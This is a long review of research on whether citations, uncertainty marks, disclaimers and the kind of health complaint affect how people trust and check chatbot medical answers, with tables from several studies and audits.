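It is also unclear why random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. The numerals looked the same until someone hovered over them, which people did on only a tenth of the answers. When people hovered over random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, roughly 0.7 points below the average for relevant citations. That would lower the whole group's average by only about 0.07 points, far less than the 0.27-point difference between the groups. The rest may come from differences between the people in the two groups, especially since the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if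 they came from ten different people.

### Broken links and unchanged trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested bad links on a much larger sample of 4,927 US adults. Everyone read the same nine answers, taken from Google's AI Overviews. Most were about public policy, but one covered how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw them without. For each person in the first group, the researchers picked three answers at random from seven and replaced one link in each with a broken or irrelevant one.

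References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a link lowered it by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But people could discover the problem only by opening that particular link, and the other links still worked. Someone who found it might also reasonably have kept believing the text, which the researchers had not changed.

The reassurance was small, and it was not statistically significant for the vaccine question or for a question on universal health care. But the vaccine answer wrongly limited its recommendation for a tetanus booster every ten years to people aged 19 to 26, while the page it cited gave a much wider age range. A 60-year-old who trusted the citation without opening it could have concluded that she didn't need a booster.

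The references also prompted some inspection. People with references spent about six seconds longer and made about 0.33 more clicks per answer. The researchers counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions, so the number of sources people opened is unknown. Even if every extra click had opened a source, people would have opened only about one source for every three answers. The extra time was concentrated in the first three answers. Similarly, the interns in Gayen and colleagues' pilot clicked most in scenario 1.

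Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more, but only by about 0.1 clicks of any kind for each extra point of trust. This seems to contradict Baier's idea, though it is very little evidence about who opens sources.

Neither experiment tested whether citations replace other kinds of checking. Researchers would need to show people the same health answers with and without citations, then record whether they search the web or contact a professional. If citations led people to call pharmacists less often, that could matter far more than a difference of a tenth of a point in trust.

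### Plenty of links, little use

People rarely use the links in chatbot answers, and a shortage of links does not explain why. In July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania collected 1,517 references from nine chatbots for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. Eight showed clickable addresses, and seven showed previews on hover. Claude gave ten references per answer and ChatGPT averaged 9.5, although DeepSeek averaged only 2.1.

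The 12 students in their test used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above four out of five, including answers from Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy. The questions were not about health, and people may take more care with medical answers. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 people, participants were sceptical of medical answers with or without source or confidence labels.

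### How often does the cited page support the answer?

In recent audits, many citations in medical answers did not fully support the claims beside them. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a program to compare 12,175 statements from Google's AI summaries, collected in September 2026, with the pages they cited. The program classified 47% of the statements as supported. It was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

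*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on unsolved questions in biomedical research. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, except that GLM-5.1 invented many of its references. Among the citations that led to something real, support for the claim varied widely:

| Model | Real citations checked | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
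| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4% | 39% | 57% |

GLM-5.1, one of the three models tested, made these judgments from titles and abstracts alone, so it probably missed some support in the full papers. A second judge, Opus 4.7, ranked the three models in the same order. The test questions were also harder than the ones patients ask. Still, the results show that a link can lead to a real paper on the right subject that doesn't support the claim.

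Support also looks worse for whole answers than for single statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by Wu and colleagues, who found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For the older GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all five statements in an answer are supported is:

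0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

A reader who opens one link and finds that it matches has therefore learned little about the other four statements.

The same paper cites work by van Dort and Heuss that may explain the mismatches. They found that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A chatbot could write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page on the same topic.

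### What is a click worth?

These audits suggest that people who open a source will often find a mismatch, but a mismatch may be weak evidence that the advice is wrong. In the Google audit, the share of supported statements in a summary was unrelated to how well it met criteria written by physicians. Summaries without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39%. These comparisons cover whole summaries, so a missing source could still be a useful warning about a particular sentence.

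Clicking a citation can help readers more by showing them what the answer left out than by exposing a false statement. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost, and false statements for 11%. For instance, the woman asking about ibuprofen might find the warning about ramipril and diuretics on a page that fully supports the chatbot's sentence.

The benefit of a citation depends on where the link leads. The summaries cited only 44% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results for the same questions. They also relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic health systems and government health services, but the differences in measured page quality were small.

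If roughly four in ten cited statements lack support, an unopened citation gives a reader little extra reason to trust a statement.

### Can a chatbot's manner get people to click?

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), at Delft University of Technology, tried to get people to open more sources by changing the chatbot's persona, the character it adopts in its writing. For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, they gave 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly persona used emojis and humour, and said filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific persona used statistics and technical terms, and called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to cause fatty deposits in the arteries.

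Each of the chatbot's three replies had two links, one to a mock journal page and one to a mock popular article, and both personas directed people to the links. One reply contained a factual error, but the linked pages were accurate. The researchers expected people to click less with the scientific persona because it would sound more certain.

Two thirds of the participants, 38 of 57, opened no links. The chatbot's persona alone did not significantly affect how many different links people opened. People who used the friendly persona loaded source pages more often, counting repeat visits, but four people loaded pages more than 20 times each and together accounted for at least 40% of all page loads.

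The effect on page loads is probably much less certain than its p-value of 0.007 implies, because the statistical method assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their average. The actual variance was about 16 times the average, before accounting for differences between participants that the model could explain.

Which persona went with more clicking also depended on health literacy. People with high health literacy clicked more with the friendly persona, and those with low health literacy clicked more with the scientific one. The middle group clicked more than the other two groups with both personas. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy may have opened the links because they struggled to understand the scientific replies, and some participants found that persona hard to follow. Each literacy group had only 17 to 22 people, split between two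 personas, so a few people who clicked a lot could have produced the whole pattern.

The personas did not make people's reliance on the chatbot detectably more appropriate. They made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the chatbot or how accurately they answered three true-or-false questions. When people explained their answers, they pointed to the chatbot more than 40 times and to a link fewer than 20 times. Some also reasoned badly from correct information. For example, one person read that headache and fatigue were symptoms and concluded that dizziness must be one too.

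Participants' comments give some direct evidence that citations can stand in for checking. One participant was "satisfied since it also pasted source links", but had not double-checked the answer. Another never used links because they felt the point of a chatbot was to get information in one place.

Degachi and colleagues propose that a chatbot for people with low health literacy could write warmly when its confidence is high and more scientifically when it is low, to prompt them to check. This seems risky, because the people who find medical language hardest would get the least readable answers when the chatbot was most likely to be wrong. Warmth is also risky, since it made people more likely to agree with wrong answers in the trivia experiment.

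### Should chatbots keep their citations?

The extra trust that citations create is small on average, which weakens the argument that chatbots should drop them because they make answers look better supported than they are. Removing them would also take away a useful tool from the minority of users who check. The people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT caught most of the errors when they looked at its sources.

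Designers could also make citations useful to people who won't open the page. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts from the source, tied to specific claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sets out a way to test clinical answers that quote their sources word for word. A program first confirms that each quotation is genuine, and a language model then judges whether it supports all, part or none of the claim. Readers could compare the claim and the quotation without leaving the answer, but a quotation can leave out an exception from elsewhere on the page.

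Citations also let outsiders audit far more answers than any reader could check. If the company fixes what the auditors find, this can protect people who never click. The Google auditors could test thousands of statements against their sources only because the summaries named those sources, and they could not do this for another 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. To judge whether the advice was right, they still needed the physicians' criteria, which work equally well on answers without citations. They also left 11% of statements unresolved because their program could not read at least one of the cited pages.

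## Do warnings and uncertainty marks lead people to check?

Marks showing a chatbot's uncertainty did not make people check medical answers more often in an experiment that logged what they did, and one kind made them check less. For this experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people the same answers with different marks of uncertainty. Other researchers have found that a reminder to verify increases people's stated intention to check, and that explaining a chatbot's risks lowers trust in it, but these findings don't show whether anyone checked.

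### "I'm not sure, but…"

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal statements that there was some uncertainty had a weaker effect.

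People who read "I'm not sure" may agree with an answer less often without checking it, because they can reject it and guess. The phrase also applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which part to look up. A chatbot may be right that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure but wrong about how many days it is safe to take. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain.

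### Three ways to show doubt

Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory or with a quick search. One was whether the US drug regulator, the FDA, has approved spironolactone for treating acne. The chatbot said yes, but the correct answer was no. The researchers had generated the chatbot's answers beforehand with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could open source links under each answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

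A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty marks. Another quarter saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar on a grey background. The researchers got this score by prompting the model to rate its own uncertainty as a percentage.

A third group saw a score for each reasoning step, in a diagram that linked the answer's central claim to the arguments for and against it. The model split its answer into these parts and gave each a percentage, which the researchers adjusted with a published method.

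The last group saw a score for each word. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives each token a probability as it writes. For a word made of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score was:

uncertainty = 1 − exp((ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Suppose the model writes "spironolactone" in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The average of their logarithms is about −0.34, which gives an uncertainty of 29%. The screen coloured less certain words a darker red. Participants could hover over a word to see its exact score, or move a slider to hide the lower scores.

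A word's score reflects how probable the model found that wording, which may have little to do with whether the statement is true. A model can split the probability between "often" and "frequently" when both would be accurate, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, point out that readers need to know this to understand highlighted words, but few patients will know it.

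The model's own uncertainty percentages have a different weakness, because when the model is wrong about a drug, its percentage may be wrong too. In the published screenshots, the uncertainty bar showed 87%, 75% and 42% for three of the wrong answers. Taken literally, 87% uncertainty on a yes-or-no question means the opposite answer is more likely. Yet people who saw the bar still accepted wrong answers about 55% of the time.

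### Fewer checks with step-by-step scores

The table gives the averages from the researchers' statistical models:

| Per question | No marks | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No significant drop | 31.8% | No significant drop |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant drop | 24.7% | No significant drop |
| Agreed with the chatbot | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
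| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People who saw a score for each step opened links and searched the web less than people who saw no marks, but the size of the drop in link clicking is doubtful. The paper reports that the group with scores opened links for 31.8% of answers overall, but for only 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. The overall rate should fall between those two figures. One of the paper's intervals for link clicking also runs past 100%, possibly because it counts clicks rather than questions.

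The direction of the change is more believable because participants' accounts match it. The step-score group said they had used the AI's answer for 74.3% of questions, compared with 67.5% in the group without marks. Twelve people in the step-score group explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw the whole-answer score and four who saw word scores.

### How a cue can take the place of a check

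Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a way of checking the answer. The diagram set out arguments for and against the answer, roughly what someone hopes to find by searching. But the same model had written the answer, the arguments and the scores, so studying the diagram was more like asking the chatbot whether it was sure than consulting a separate source.

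A reader could miss the error in the chatbot's spironolactone answer this way. One source listed under the answer was called "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". "Off-label" means that the regulator has not approved the use, so a reader who knew the term could have caught the error from the title alone.

Some people also take a confidence score to mean that the answer has already been checked. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that if the AI was very confident, it must have double-checked, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Another would use the score to decide how much research to do. Some interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of it that was accurate, and others how closely it followed its source. Several switched between these meanings during their interview.

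In the experiment, step scores seem mainly to have led people to skip searches that would have confirmed a right answer, so the skipped searches may not have mattered much. People who saw step scores ran web searches on 33.9% of wrong answers but only 15.7% of right ones. The group without marks ran searches on 34.2% of all answers, with no significant difference between right and wrong ones. Both groups accepted about 52% of the wrong answers.

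But that is a low standard, because the questions were hard to look up. One participant who reported careful web searches still got only half of them right. Skipping a check would matter more for a question that a reliable page could answer.

People in the step-score group were also less confident in their own answers, so doubt alone did not lead people to check the sources. They may have been less confident because the diagram showed them weak points in the answer, or because they had looked up less information.

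### Why did red words increase agreement?

Scores on individual words raised people's agreement with the chatbot by about six percentage points, whether its answers were right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same.

With a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, the same shift would raise the share of correct decisions by about five points:

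0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6 ≈ 4.8

People would still be accepting more of the chatbot's errors, when uncertainty marks are meant to help them accept fewer. Most words had little or no red, which may have made people think the rest of the answer was sound. Some participants said the red words guided their attention, while others found them distracting.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because a bar, a diagram and coloured words also differ in appearance and in how long they take to read. The participants were nearly all graduates, and the search tools were prominent on the screen. Participants checked often even without marks, so marks had less room to increase checking than they would among people who rarely check.

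### What older adults said they would do

A short reminder made older people in China more inclined to verify chatbot answers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, recruited 200 adults aged 60 or over at community centres, in clinic waiting areas and through groups on the messaging app WeChat. Each person saw screenshots of two chatbot conversations, one about a service or travel decision and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness.

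Half of the participants saw the plain conversations. The other half saw the same answers with a row of source labels and a short message underneath. The message said that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader's circumstances, and advised checking authoritative sources and consulting a professional where appropriate.

| | Plain screen | With labels and reminder | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
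|---|---|---|---|
| Verification intention (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | Odds × 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

The rise in intention is equivalent to about three in ten people moving up one point on the scale and everyone else staying the same. Some of the rise may be politeness, because the reminder told people to check authoritative sources and consult professionals, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would. They could easily have guessed the desired answer.

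About a third of the participants had help from a relative or an interviewer, who could read the screen aloud. These participants may have heard the reminder from another person. Among the 134 people who completed the survey alone, the estimated effect was smaller, at 0.22 points, and its interval just included zero.

Yu and colleagues measured only whether people opened the source information. The raw gap of 15 percentage points would be statistically significant by the usual test. But the group that saw the reminder happened to include 30 people with a college education, compared with 14 in the other group. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the researchers could no longer rule out that the additions made no difference.

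It was also a weak test of checking. The button that opened the source information was below the survey questions, so people in both groups reached it after answering questions about verification. Pressing it opened a brief, neutral panel within the survey, so nobody had to visit a website or judge whether a source supported the answer.

### Labels that named no source

The source labels in this experiment read "authoritative source A", "authoritative source B" and "public service information source". Yu and colleagues kept them generic so that participants would not think the answer had really come from a particular institution. The reputation of a famous hospital therefore cannot explain the results, but participants also had no named source whose reliability they could judge.

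A commercial chatbot should not copy labels such as "Authoritative source A", which describe a source as reliable but leave out the name readers would need to find it. Like a citation that nobody opens, such a label could reassure people without helping them check.

The results may not carry over to real citations either. The name of a national health service might attract more clicks, or it might reassure people enough that they don't click. Real citations also take effort to read and compare. The additions in this experiment did not make the screens harder to understand, possibly because they did not include real citations. The experiment did not test the labels without the reminder, so the reminder may have produced the whole effect.

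People's memory of source cues was unreliable too. Fifteen per cent of those who saw the plain screen said it had shown a source prompt, and a quarter of those who saw the labels did not report one.

Finally, the people who saw the additions found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy, even though none of its answers was false. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may be underreliance on accurate advice.

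### Less trust, but no clearer idea of when to rely

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation of the risks works better than the usual warning at the bottom of a chatbot's screen. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a bad health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. They also had to rate how important each card was.

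Some cards covered the general risks of language models, and others covered risks specific to health. Some sets also explained why the risks arise, for instance that a model generates text from probabilities and often cannot trace where a statement came from. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about their attitudes.

Average trust in chatbots was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the standard line. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who saw only the standard line trusted chatbots more than the average card reader did.

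Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about general risks, even though both used health examples. Explaining how the risks arise had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health, although the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

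The effects depended on AI literacy, which the researchers scored from 0 to 2 using two factual questions about language models. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least had the most trust in chatbots and the most confidence in their own decisions. Combining the published averages with the estimated effect of literacy gives these approximate changes for people who read the cards:

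| AI literacy score | Change in trust (5-point scale) | Change in confidence about when to rely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The cards therefore brought the least knowledgeable people closer to everyone else. Zhou and colleagues had hoped to raise confidence, and they consider it a limitation that these people's confidence didn't rise. But confidence is useful only if the person's judgment is good, and a drop may be healthy in someone who was confident without knowing much about chatbots. The experiment didn't test whether people relied on the right answers, so we can't tell from it whether the drop was healthy.

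The evidence for the pattern in confidence is also stronger than the evidence for the one in trust. The researchers tested several personal characteristics, which made a chance finding more likely, and only the confidence result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for this. People who enjoy analytical thinking less also tended to lose confidence after reading the cards.

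Participants' comments suggest why caution did not lead to better decisions. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but that shows only where they would start looking, not whether they would check a chatbot's answer.

### A confidence label that outweighed nothing but moved everyone

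Labels that rate an answer's reliability, sometimes called factuality indicators, can mislead people as easily as they help them. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct labetalol answer gave a usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gave 500 mg.

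Some screenshots showed a high or low confidence label, a percentage, or source icons, either alone or with a sentence saying, for example, that not all sources agreed. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, whether or not the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, the same ratings they gave right and wrong answers, respectively. The confidence labels therefore affected people's judgments as much as correctness did, even though the labels had no connection to whether the answers were right. A wrong answer labeled high confidence would have looked about as accurate as a right answer labeled low confidence.

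These differences are small, and Warren and colleagues measured impressions rather than behaviour. When participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator stopped mattering, and trust fell further if the label had indicated high confidence. Patients at home usually don't find out whether an answer is right before they take a tablet.

The same researchers' survey suggests that people want to know how confident a chatbot is more than they seek out that information. For health advice, 79% of respondents said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of verifying an answer.

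### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people do something before they can accept an answer. Bo and colleagues had 400 people attempt two logic problems from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers at both stages.

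Some people got plain advice. Others got advice with a disclaimer about relying on it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or guidance that left them to work out the last step to the answer themselves.

The changes generally reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell which advice to follow, and only on the logic problems. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people's impressions worse. Withholding the answer helped people stick to their own judgment when it was better than the advice, but they took significantly longer. In some situations, people's confidence rose more after they decided wrongly whether to follow the advice than after they decided correctly.

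This experiment can't show whether guessing first helps, because everyone guessed first, including those who got plain advice. Bo and colleagues added this step because people recruited online may otherwise accept advice without thinking about the problem. They also chose problems that a search engine could not easily solve, so participants had to test the advice by reasoning.

Other experiments give little reason to think that a first guess or a pause alone helps much. The physicians who used the AI system CORA also gave their own answers first, and participants in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues had to wait ten seconds before moving on. Both groups still often accepted wrong answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the guess or the pause, so either step could have helped somewhat.

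Asking people to guess before they see the answer also seems poorly suited to many medical questions. The woman with the sore knee has little basis for guessing whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets. Asking her a few quick questions about her tablets and kidneys first would probably be more useful.

### Telling people what to check

Marks seem more useful when they come with a specific suggestion. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *U-Lens* with 18 people aged 18 to 26, who checked AI-written texts about historical figures, events and scientific topics. Each person could make up to five checks before passing a text on to an imaginary teammate.

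For one text, participants saw every sentence labeled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, which listed the most doubtful points in order. Selecting a point showed what might be wrong with it and how to check it. U-Lens might suggest a web search for a date, or a follow-up question for a vague phrase.

| Average per person | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
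| Time for the whole task (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on points with no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the points checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

People finished sooner and made far fewer unnecessary checks with U-Lens. The difference in correct judgments was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 18 people. Both versions used the same estimates of how well the text was supported, so much of the benefit probably came from how U-Lens presented the doubts, although it also looked for doubtful links between statements.

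The researchers trained those estimates on examples that another AI had judged using web searches, so the estimates are probably a better guide to errors than a confidence percentage that a model states for itself. The researchers also chose texts with a reasonable number of errors. In a health answer with one mistake or none, more of the suggested checks would find no error.

U-Lens doesn't show that suggestions get people to check, because everyone had to use all five checks. Six participants worried that the list broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. This drawback would matter for medicines, because a missing warning has no words to mark, so a reader who looks only at marked words could easily overlook the omission.

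### When is a warning worth what it costs?

Whether a warning is worth having depends on how much overreliance it prevents and how much underreliance it causes. Suppose the chatbot is right for a share p of questions. The warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers by a and of right answers by b, and accepting a wrong answer does H times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The warning does more good than harm if:

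(1 − p) × a × H > p × b

If the chatbot is right nine times out of ten and the warning lowers acceptance of all answers equally, H has to be more than 9. That is plausible for the ibuprofen question, where rejecting a right answer would mean a sore knee for a night and accepting a wrong one could injure her kidneys. It is much less plausible for a question about what "diuretic" means, and H could fall below 1 when the question is whether to call an ambulance.

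Putting the same warning on every answer therefore makes little sense. A disclaimer may also work better for some symptoms than for others, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues could measure this loss of attention, because both teams tested people in a single session.

A warning on a correct answer usually does less harm if it leads people to check the answer than if it only makes them distrust it, because those who check will usually end up following the answer and lose mainly time. A reminder that suggests a specific check, such as asking a pharmacist about ibuprofen and ramipril, seems more likely to prompt checking than a percentage or a general statement that AI makes mistakes. But delay can be dangerous, so advice to seek emergency care should not come with a reminder to verify it first.

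## How does the health scenario change what people question?

People question some wrong health answers much more readily than others. In a survey published in July 2026, 11.3% of participants judged a wrong answer about heartburn to be accurate, compared with 35.7% for a wrong answer about a headache with visual disturbance. The cause is hard to identify because changing the scenario can change how hard the error is to see, how serious the matter feels, and how much the person already knows, all at the same time.

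All three may discourage the woman with the sore knee from checking. The chatbot's sentence about ibuprofen omits an exception but contains no false statement for her to notice. A painkiller from the supermarket doesn't feel dangerous. If she has taken ibuprofen before without trouble, she may think she already knows the answer.

### Five wrong answers

For that survey, reported in *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 written exchanges with a chatbot. Most participants lived in Germany, the UK or Switzerland. An AI tool had written three exchanges for each of five complaints, and one in each set of three gave wrong advice. Participants rated whether the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

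| Wrong answer about | Wording | Judged accurate | Judged inaccurate | Would follow it (1–7) | Would seek a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 35.7% | 41.7% | 3.71 | 74% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% | 41.7% | 3.75 | 88% |
| Rash | Confident | 21.7% | 58.3% | 2.87 | About 88% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17.4% | 71.3% | 2.54 | Unclear |
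| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% | 76.5% | 2.44 | 89% |

(The paper gives 40.9% as the share who would seek a second opinion on the fever answer. It also reports that at most 20.9% were neutral and 15.7% disagreed on any answer without a disclaimer, which would leave at least 63% agreeing.)

The wrong heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", an absolute claim that people can doubt without medical training. The wrong headache answer suggested eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which is reasonable advice for many headaches, but it failed to treat the visual disturbance as a possible sign of something worse. The gap between the two scenarios may be due more to these particular texts than to the conditions themselves. Scenarios also differed widely in difficulty in Gayen and colleagues' pilot.

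Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot errors about chest pain and childhood fever more easily because they know these can be dangerous, while rashes and heartburn leave more room for mistakes. Their figures only partly support this, since more people caught the heartburn error than any other, and only the headache error fooled more people than the chest pain error.

The wording could account for part of this. The two wrong answers that people accepted most often were both tentative, and the other three were confident. A tentative answer such as "It's probably just eye strain" is harder to call false than a confident one. But each complaint had only one wrong answer, so nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the complaint.

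People's ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded seem to have depended more on the content of its answers than on their phrasing. The correct answers with tentative wording averaged about 5.3 out of 7 for sounding confident, while the wrong answers with confident wording averaged about 4.0.

Denecke and Gabarron report that in some scenarios, but not others, more people wanted a second opinion when the answer had a disclaimer. This comparison is rough because they never showed the same answer with and without a disclaimer, and the disclaimers differed in wording and strength. Among answers with a disclaimer, the share of people who wanted a second opinion ranged from 50% for a correct rash answer to 89% for the wrong heartburn answer. Almost as many wanted one after the wrong answers about chest pain and rash, which had no disclaimer, so people probably responded more to the advice than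 to the disclaimer.

The researchers decided which answers were accurate, and no clinician checked them. They also showed the exchanges in a fixed order. If that order followed the published numbering, each wrong answer came right after a correct one about the same complaint, which would have made the error easier to see. People at home might miss more errors because they don't have a correct answer to compare against.

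### When a complaint feels serious

A serious symptom may make people want a second opinion even when they see nothing wrong with the answer. Participants were equally likely to judge the chest pain and headache answers inaccurate (41.7% for each), yet 88% wanted a second opinion about the chest pain and 74% about the headache. One pair of answers isn't enough to establish this, but the difference fits the common advice never to ignore chest pain.

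The type of health problem can also change how people question the chatbot itself. In *Health Inquiry with AI*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations in which 48 people in China role-played having an ordinary, an embarrassing or a mental health problem. Participants asked more questions about embarrassing problems, such as unexplained bumps on the skin, than about the other two kinds. With mental health problems, they expressed more worry and volunteered more about themselves. Making the chatbot more empathetic lengthened their replies by five or six Chinese characters but had no significant effect on how often they asked questions. Extra questions, like those about embarrassing problems, may bring out details that improve a chatbot's answer.

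An older experiment, *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), found no effect of question type on trust. It had 21 people, most of them under 25, look up health questions with Google and with ChatGPT, which used a GPT-4 model from July 2023 that couldn't search the web. Participants trusted ChatGPT's information more, at 4.05 out of 5 compared with 3.77 for Google. Their trust barely changed between general facts, treatment advice, and symptoms and diagnosis.

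However, these categories don't measure seriousness. "How can I lower my heart rate?" is a treatment question whether it comes from a curious runner or someone with palpitations. The questions also came from an online forum rather than from the participants' own lives.

In interviews, the participants said they paid more attention to what they were advised to do. One would drink water and stay in bed on the basis of online advice, but wouldn't take a pill. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) found something similar among 15 people who thought aloud while asking a chatbot about imagined complaints such as migraine and high blood pressure. Four of them set limits, such as no longer consulting the chatbot once it mentioned medication or tests.

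This rule is easy to apply and probably catches much of the riskiest advice, but it fails when the dangerous advice is to do nothing, as with the heartburn and headache answers.

### What people already know

Feeling knowledgeable may not help people spot errors, even though actual knowledge should. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were more familiar with a topic were less likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. They may have half-remembered the same popular misconception the chatbot repeated.

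Participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they judged health information largely by what they already knew, including their past experience with each tool. One participant no longer fully trusted ChatGPT after looking up the references it supplied and finding that every one was wrong.

Others test a chatbot before they rely on it. Five people in Ramesh and colleagues' study wanted to see how it performed before they gave it personal details, and participants described starting with trial questions such as "what are migraines?" A good answer shows only that the chatbot can define a common illness. The person now trusts the chatbot more, even though it could still be wrong about an unusual combination of symptoms.

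Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between health literacy and trust. But they measured health literacy by asking people how confident they felt about understanding health information, and 109 of the 115 felt at least somewhat confident. A test of actual knowledge might give a different result.

### Right answers that got lost in conversation

All of these surveys used prewritten questions or scenarios, but real users have to describe the problem themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, found that much goes wrong when they do. The trial assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most of the second group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service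 website.

Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. One group of doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and another had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

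| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
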